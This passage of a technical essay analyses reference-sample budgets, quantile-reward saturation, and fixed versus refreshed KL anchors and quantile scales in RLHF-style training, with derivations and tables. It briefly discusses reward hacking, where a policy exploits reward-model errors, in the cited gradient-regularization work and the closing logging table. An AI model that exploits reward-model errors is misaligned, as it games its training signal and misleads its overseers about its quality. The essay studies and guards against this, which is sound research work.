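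### More prompts or more samples per prompt

The earlier argument for keeping $n$ at 1 was based only on the number of reference samples. Training on an additional prompt also takes computation, so it is worth learning a little more from each one. The following simplified calculation assumes an unlimited supply of prompts, continuous rewards, and training responses with uniform quantiles. The measure of success is the variance of the average label.

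Suppose each prompt has $n$ reference samples, at a cost of one unit each, and one training response, at a cost of three. A budget of $C$ units pays for $C/(n+3)$ prompts. The true quantiles have variance $1/12$, and the sampling noise adds $1/(6n)$ on average, so the average label has variance

$$\frac{n+3}{C}\left(\frac1{12}+\frac1{6n}\right)=\frac{1}{12C}\left(n+5+\frac6n\right)$$

This is smallest at $n=\sqrt6\approx 2.4$. Two and three samples give the same variance, one sample gives 20 percent more, and 100 samples give more than ten times as much.

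With $m$ training responses per prompt, all ranked against the same $n$ samples, the cost per prompt is $n+3m$. Using the earlier formula for errors that such responses share, the optimum becomes

$$n=\sqrt{3m(m+1)}$$

which is roughly $1.7m$ when $m$ is large, so a prompt that supplies many training responses justifies a longer list. The table compares this optimum with the sample sizes in the two main papers, again assuming one PPO response per prompt and epoch.

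| Experiment | Training responses per prompt | Reference samples used | Calculated optimum | Extra variance compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRPO, Magpie-Air | 2 | 1 | 4 | 60% |
| QRPO, UltraFeedback | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3% |
| QRPO, LeetCode | 20 | 20 | 35 | 8% |
| InfAlign-CTRL | 80 | 100 | 139 | 3% |

Most of the difference between the choices of $n=1$ and $n=100$ comes from how many training responses use each list. The variance also changes slowly near the optimum, so an error of a factor of two in $n$ matters little.

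Slow generation lowers the optimal number of reference samples per prompt, $n$. If a reference sample takes $w$ units instead of one, the optimal $n$ falls by a factor of $\sqrt w$, and with one training response and $w=6$ it is a single sample. The optimal $n$ rises when prompts are scarce, because once a run uses every available prompt, as on the small LeetCode set, any remaining budget has to go into more samples or more training responses for the same prompts.

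## Keeping the reference fixed or updating it

A training run uses the reference policy to anchor the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can move, and to supply the quantile scale, which determines which responses count as good. Most methods use the same frozen model for both, but either could be updated without the other. For example, one could penalize distance from the starting model while ranking responses against a newer one.

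*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that alignment work almost always anchors to the initial fine-tuned model, as in InstructGPT and Claude, whereas classical PPO used the previous version of the policy. QRPO and InfAlign-CTRL also keep the scale fixed. Iterative versions of BOND update the anchor and the scale together.

QRPO's formula for the partition function requires the two to be the same policy, because $Z$ averages $e^{q/\beta}$ over the anchor's responses, and their quantiles are uniform only on the anchor's own scale. Suppose that after one round of training we move the anchor to the new policy but keep the old scale. The anchor's quantiles now have density $e^{u/\beta}/Z_q$, so the correct constant is

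$$Z=\frac{1}{Z_q}\int_0^1 e^{2u/\beta}\,du=\frac{e^{1/\beta}+1}{2}$$

At $\beta=0.1$, $Z$ is about 11,000 instead of 2,203, and the threshold for raising a response's probability is 0.93 instead of 0.77. Code that keeps the old constant would raise the probability of responses between the two thresholds when it should lower it. InfAlign-CTRL doesn't have this problem because it trains with PPO, which never uses $Z$.

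### What a fixed scale offers, and when it runs out

A fixed scale needs one batch job, and the reward stays the same throughout training. Updating the scale can change rewards a lot. At $\beta=0.1$, a response at quantile 0.9 on the original scale is only at quantile 0.37 on the optimal policy's scale. If a PPO run switched scales at that point, the network that predicts expected rewards would have to relearn them.

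A fixed reference also keeps the score easy to interpret. Balashankar and colleagues define the win rate of one policy over another as the probability that a response from the first outscores a response from the second, with ties counting half. They show that this equals the first policy's mean calibrated reward when the second policy is the reference. With a fixed reference, the average reward in the training log is therefore a win rate against a known model. This win rate is based on the reward model's scores rather than users' judgments, and Balashankar and colleagues used a separate judge for their evaluations.

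The weakness of a fixed scale is saturation. To find the saturated share at QRPO's exact optimum, we average $u^n$, the probability that a response with true quantile $u$ beats all $n$ samples, over the optimal policy's quantiles:

$$S=\frac{1}{Z_q}\int_0^1 u^n e^{u/\beta}\,du$$

For small $\beta$, the exponential approximation for the distance from the top, $d=1-u$, together with $(1-d)^n\approx e^{-nd}$, gives

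$$S\approx\int_0^\infty \frac1\beta e^{-d/\beta}\,e^{-nd}\,dd=\frac{1}{1+n\beta}$$

With $n=20$, this is $1/3$ at $\beta=0.1$ and $1/1.2=0.83$ at $\beta=0.01$. Evaluating the exact integral gives 33 and 83 percent.

| Reference samples | Before training | Optimum at $\beta=0.1$ | Optimum at $\beta=0.01$ | Optimum at $\beta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
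| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Keeping the share below 10 percent takes about $9/\beta$ samples, or 90 at $\beta=0.1$ and 900 at $\beta=0.01$. At $\beta=0.1$, drawing more samples from the original reference is a good way to address saturation.

The loss of signal is worse for algorithms that compare responses within a prompt, because all of a prompt's responses are scored against the same stored list. With 20 samples and $\beta=0.01$, all eight responses in a group would be saturated for about 60 percent of prompts, and those prompts would provide no training signal. At $\beta=0.1$, this would happen for about 2 percent of prompts. In offline QRPO, labels don't saturate further as the policy improves because the training responses don't change, but the problem returns when training uses fresh responses.

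Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that the quantiles become less informative when the model improves drastically beyond the reference. They propose iterative training, in which the latest policy becomes the new reference and supplies new samples, as in many open post-training pipelines. They cite the Llama 3 models, which Meta trained with several rounds of DPO at $\beta=0.1$, updating the reference and sampling from it each round. They expect QRPO to fit easily into such a pipeline, but all their experiments use a fixed reference.

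### Refreshing the scale in steps or continuously

The simplest way to update the reference is to refresh it periodically. Training pauses after a set number of steps, a copy of the current policy becomes the new reference, and the batch job runs again. The saturated share then drops back to $1/(n+1)$, but every refresh requires repeating the full estimation.

Sessa and colleagues tested this by comparing iterative BOND with fixed-reference runs on their summarization task. The iterative runs were trained toward best-of-2 or best-of-4 of an anchor updated every 1,000 steps, and the fixed runs toward best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 of the original model. Reward and log quantile kept rising in the iterative runs but levelled off in the fixed ones, earliest for the smallest $N$.

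This is weaker evidence for moving the scale than it looks, since a fixed run should level off when it reaches its target. The mean log quantile of the best of $N$ responses is $-1/N$, so a best-of-4 run reaches its target at −0.25, however good its quantile estimates are. Poor estimates near the top may also have contributed, because at the best-of-$N$ optimum a share $N/(N+n)$ of responses is saturated, which is half for $N=16$ with the 16 samples used here. The experiment can't separate the two causes. The iterative runs also had essentially the same trade-off between log quantile and KL divergence as the fixed ones. They went further along the same curve, and a large $N$ didn't have to be chosen in advance.

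J-BOND replaces the occasional jump with an anchor that follows the policy slowly. After every training step, the anchor's weights move a small fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the policy's weights:

$$\theta_{\text{anchor}}\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{anchor}}+\eta\,\theta$$

J-BOND's anchor policy is an exponential moving average of the policy's past weights. Stored samples would be out of date after one step, so J-BOND draws two new anchor samples for every prompt in a batch.

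On Gemma 7B, Sessa and colleagues compared an averaged anchor ($\eta=0.02$) with one hard-updated every 50 steps. Reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the policy with the averaged anchor stayed much closer to the starting model. The averaged anchor lags 49 steps behind the policy on average and the hard-updated one only about 25, although Sessa and colleagues treat the two settings as roughly equivalent in speed. The runs therefore differ in lag as well as smoothing.

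On Gemma 2B, larger values of $\eta$ (among 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) raised the reward faster. Adding a further KL penalty towards the moving anchor slowed the drift from the starting model and improved the trade-off between reward and drift. The anchor's speed therefore controls regularization, much as $\beta$ does with a fixed reference. The KL anchor and the quantile scale moved together in all these runs, so it is unclear which of the two updates helped.

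### Ranking against the current policy

If the refresh happens at every step, the reference is the current policy itself, and its responses are already at hand. A group-based algorithm samples $G$ responses to a prompt and can rank each against the others. With rank $\rho=1$ for the best, the leave-one-out quantile is

$$\hat q=\frac{G-\rho}{G-1}$$

Three papers use this quantity under other names. The reward in *RankBuffer* (2026) and the rank-normalized advantage in *HumorGen* (2026) are both $2\hat q-1$. (An advantage is a reward minus an estimate of the expected reward.) *GOPO* (2026) spaces its advantages evenly from −2 to 2, which is $4\hat q-2$. The multipliers matter when there is a KL penalty, because multiplying $\hat q$ by four has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by four.

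GRPO's usual normalization subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Like a quantile, this removes a prompt's offset and spread, but it keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, and so only one gap, the division leaves only the sign of the reward difference, which makes GRPO a pure rank comparison.

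For larger groups, the effect of the division varies irregularly with group size. In a test with a bonus for diverse answers, the division moved the point where training settles by up to 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the calculated values. Replacing normalized rewards with ranks will therefore probably change the final policy, even if the order of answers within each group stays the same.

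*GOPO* claims that using only the order of the rewards improves on GRPO for tasks without checkable answers. *HumorGen* kept standard normalization at first because the distances between its Elo ratings, which are computed from pairwise contests, carry information about how strong a preference is. But those ratings were strongly right-skewed, with a median advantage of −0.479. Switching to ranks brought the median to zero by construction.

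Ranks against the current policy never saturate. Their average is always 0.5, but training continues because the algorithm makes the higher-ranked responses more likely and then ranks the next group afresh. The drawback is that small reward differences are magnified whether or not they reflect real differences in quality. For example, two responses with original quantiles of 0.98 and 0.99 are 0.01 apart. Ranked against a policy that has reached best-of-16, they have quantiles of $0.98^{16}=0.72$ and $0.99^{16}=0.85$, a gap of 0.13. If the reward model is right about which is better, the larger gap recovers signal that a fixed scale was losing. If the two are equally good, the moving scale has magnified a reward model error by a factor of 13, and it will magnify even smaller errors as training continues.

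### Evidence on refresh schedules

Most recent experiments update only the KL anchor and leave the reward unchanged. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training for reasoning, found that the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so that the policy hardly changes. To fix this, it periodically resets the anchor to a recent copy of the policy and reinitializes the optimizer's state.

*ARMOR* (2026), which stabilizes training with samples from an anchor policy, compared resets every 80, 120 and 160 steps with no resets. All the versions with resets reached a higher ceiling. Starting the method from a checkpoint whose performance had already dropped still improved the model, but starting from the peak checkpoint produced a markedly better one. Refreshing the reference on a fixed schedule can copy a policy that has just got worse, so it makes sense to evaluate a checkpoint before making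 it the reference.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offer an explanation for why resets help. They found that resetting the anchor leads to flatter regions, where small changes to the network's weights alter the reward less, and that the reward model is more accurate there. They also compared resetting the anchor with keeping it fixed and shrinking the penalty to $\beta/i$ in round $i$. Resetting did better even though both schedules have the same optimum in theory, which suggests that the path taken during training also affects the result.

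None of this tests a moving quantile scale. *RankBuffer* comes closer. For each prompt it keeps an ordered list of earlier responses, called anchors, and a language model acting as judge places every new response in an interval between two of them. Responses that land in the same interval go through a second, direct comparison. The list follows the policy through three rules:

- If new responses fall below the lowest anchor or above the highest, the most extreme one becomes a new end point.
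- If three or more fall into one inner interval, a middle one becomes an anchor there.
- An inner anchor goes if no response has landed next to it for a set number of epochs.

In a run on 1,000 prompts, the average list grew from four anchors to 5.4 after the first epoch and 7.5 after the fourth. Most of the added anchors were at the top and in the middle of the list. The table compares lists that kept changing with lists frozen after the first epoch. Scores are averages over four chat benchmarks.

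| First anchors from | Kept updating | Frozen after one epoch | Extra judge tokens for updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing dataset of ranked responses | 57.27 | 55.01 | 31% |
| The policy itself | 55.34 | 56.54 | 26% |

Updating the anchors helped when the first ones came from other models and hurt when they came from the policy. This is plausible because the policy's own responses start out in the right range. But the differences are one to two points, the table gives no error bars, and the same model judged both the benchmarks and the training responses.

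The experiment also provides little evidence about reward quantiles. *RankBuffer* rewards a response for its rank within its group, so the list only helps to sort the group and doesn't set the reward's scale. The list's anchors couldn't serve as reference samples either, because the update rules select them for being extreme or in the middle, and an empirical quantile needs random draws.

### Several rounds of training

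Matrenok and colleagues support iterative training with a piece of algebra. If the optimal policy of round one becomes the anchor for round two, the second optimum is

$$\pi_{(2)}\;\propto\;\pi_{(1)}\,e^{R/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2R/\beta}$$

so $N$ rounds at $\beta$ lead to the same policy as one round at $\beta/N$. They conclude that a few cautious rounds can approach what a single aggressive one achieves, with better control along the way.

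The algebra is correct when the reward $R$ stays the same, as it does for raw rewards and for quantiles on the original scale. The remedy for saturation requires re-estimating the quantiles from the new reference, which changes the reward.

The best-of-$N$ methods illustrate the difference. They use the reward $\log q$ with $1/\beta=N-1$, so for best-of-4 the first round multiplies the reference probability by $q^3$. If a second round uses the first policy as its anchor but still measures $q$ against the original reference, it multiplies by $q^3$ again. The total factor is then $q^6$, which corresponds to best-of-7.

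If we re-estimate the scale after the first round, the second round uses quantiles relative to the new policy. A best-of-4 response falls at or below original quantile $q$ only if all four draws do, so its new quantile is $q^4$. The second round therefore multiplies the first round's weight of $q^3$ by $(q^4)^3=q^{12}$, which gives $q^{15}$, the weight for best-of-16. This makes sense, because the best of four responses that are each the best of four is the best of 16. Sessa and colleagues state the general rule that $M$ rounds of best-of-$N$ give best-of-$N^M$. On a fixed scale, $M$ rounds give only best-of-$(1+M(N-1))$.

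Separating the anchor from the scale gives four combinations. The last two columns describe the policy after round two.

| KL anchor | Quantile scale | After round two | After round three | Mean original quantile | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | best-of-4 | best-of-4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Updated | Fixed | best-of-7 | best-of-10 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| Fixed | Updated | best-of-13 | best-of-40 | 0.93 | 1.64 |
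| Updated | Updated | best-of-16 | best-of-64 | 0.94 | 1.84 |

Updating the scale adds far more pressure than updating the anchor. Under the logarithm, the drift continues even with a fixed anchor. In the third row, each round turns best-of-$k$ into best-of-$(3k+1)$, so $k$ grows without limit.

*Faster WIND* (2024) proves that such rounds of best-of-$N$ converge to the equilibrium of a two-policy game in which each policy maximizes the logarithm of its win rate against the other. With a single reward model, that equilibrium puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. If the original reference is mixed back in at every round, at suitable rates, the rounds instead converge to the equilibrium of a game that penalizes deviation from the reference.

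QRPO's plain quantile behaves similarly. After one round at a small $\beta$, a response at quantile $v$ under the new policy has an original quantile of about $1+\beta\log v$. The second round brings $v$ to within about $\beta$ of the top on average, so the original quantile is within about $\beta^2$ of the top. After $M$ rounds, the average distance from the top is therefore roughly $\beta^M$ if the quantiles are re-estimated each round, compared with $\beta/M$ on a fixed scale. The table gives the results for $\beta=0.1$ when the anchor moves after every round.

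| Rounds | Fixed scale: mean original quantile | KL from the starting model | Re-estimated scale: mean original quantile | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 0.989 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.967 | 2.4 | 0.9989 | 5.8 |

Someone who runs two rounds at $\beta=0.1$ with re-estimated quantiles, expecting the equivalent of 0.05, will get the equivalent of about 0.011. Getting near 0.05 requires $\beta=0.2$ in each round. By my calculation from the same formulas, this gives a mean quantile of 0.95 and a KL divergence of 2.0, the same as two rounds at 0.1 on a fixed scale.

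With a plain quantile, keeping the anchor fixed does limit the drift, because the reward can't exceed 1. Suppose an algorithm ranks responses against the current policy, with a KL penalty towards the starting model, and training settles. At that point the policy is optimal for the scale that it generates itself. Writing $G(u)$ for its own quantile at original quantile $u$, this means that $G'(u)$ is proportional to $e^{G(u)/\beta}$, and the solution is

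$$G'(u)=\frac{\beta c}{1-cu},\qquad c=1-e^{-1/\beta}$$

The mean original quantile of this policy is $1/c-\beta$, the same as at the optimum for a fixed scale. At $\beta=0.1$ both are 0.90, but this policy's KL divergence is 2.7 instead of 1.3. At $\beta=0.01$ it is 45 instead of 3.6. A policy trained to beat its own responses keeps moving towards responses that the starting model would almost never write, which hardly change its win rate against the starting model. If the goal is to raise that win rate, ranking within the group wastes much of the allowed KL divergence. It makes sense only if the extreme responses are valuable in themselves and the reward model still scores them reliably.

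### What to log

Whichever reference supplies the training reward, it is useful to keep the first list of reference samples and regularly rank fresh responses from the current policy against it on held-out prompts. With little extra work, this gives the share of saturated responses, the mean quantile, and the distance from the original model. The distance is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model even if training has since updated the anchor.

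For a plain quantile on a fixed scale, theory gives a value for each at the optimum: $1/(1+n\beta)$ for the saturated share, $1-\beta$ for the mean quantile and $\log(1/\beta)-1$ for the distance. Combining the last two gives the smallest distance at which a policy can reach a mean quantile $\bar q$ above about 0.8:

$$D_{\min}\approx-\log(1-\bar q)-1$$

A mean quantile of 0.95 requires a distance of 2.0. If the logged distance is 20, most of the change in the policy has not improved its rank. A real network always moves somewhat further than necessary, because learning from one prompt changes its responses to others. The trend in the distance is therefore more informative than its level.

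The mean quantile is much harder to interpret when the reference is updated. If the reference is a recent copy of the policy, a mean near 0.5 can mean that training has stalled or only that the copy is very recent. The mean quantile against the original reference distinguishes these cases until it gets close to 1.

An outside judge should also compare the policy with the starting model, since each of the three numbers either depends on the reward model or doesn't measure quality.

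| Reading | What it argues for |
|---|---|
| Saturated share close to $1/(n+1)$ | Keep the reference. A refresh would cost a batch job and restore almost nothing. |
| Saturated share high, $\beta$ around 0.1, judge sees improvement | Draw more samples from the original reference. |
| Saturated share high, $\beta$ around 0.01 or below, judge sees improvement | Refresh the anchor and the scale together, and raise $\beta$ for the next round. |
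| Mean original quantile well above $1-\beta$ | The policy has gone further than the objective intended. Look for a scale that has moved or a KL penalty computed against the wrong model. |
| Distance rising, mean original quantile flat but below about 0.95 | Stop refreshing, and raise $\beta$ or return to the original anchor. |
| Mean original quantile rising, judge's win rate flat or falling | Stop training on this reward model. A refresh would restore the reward differences between saturated responses, and with them the incentive to exploit its errors. |
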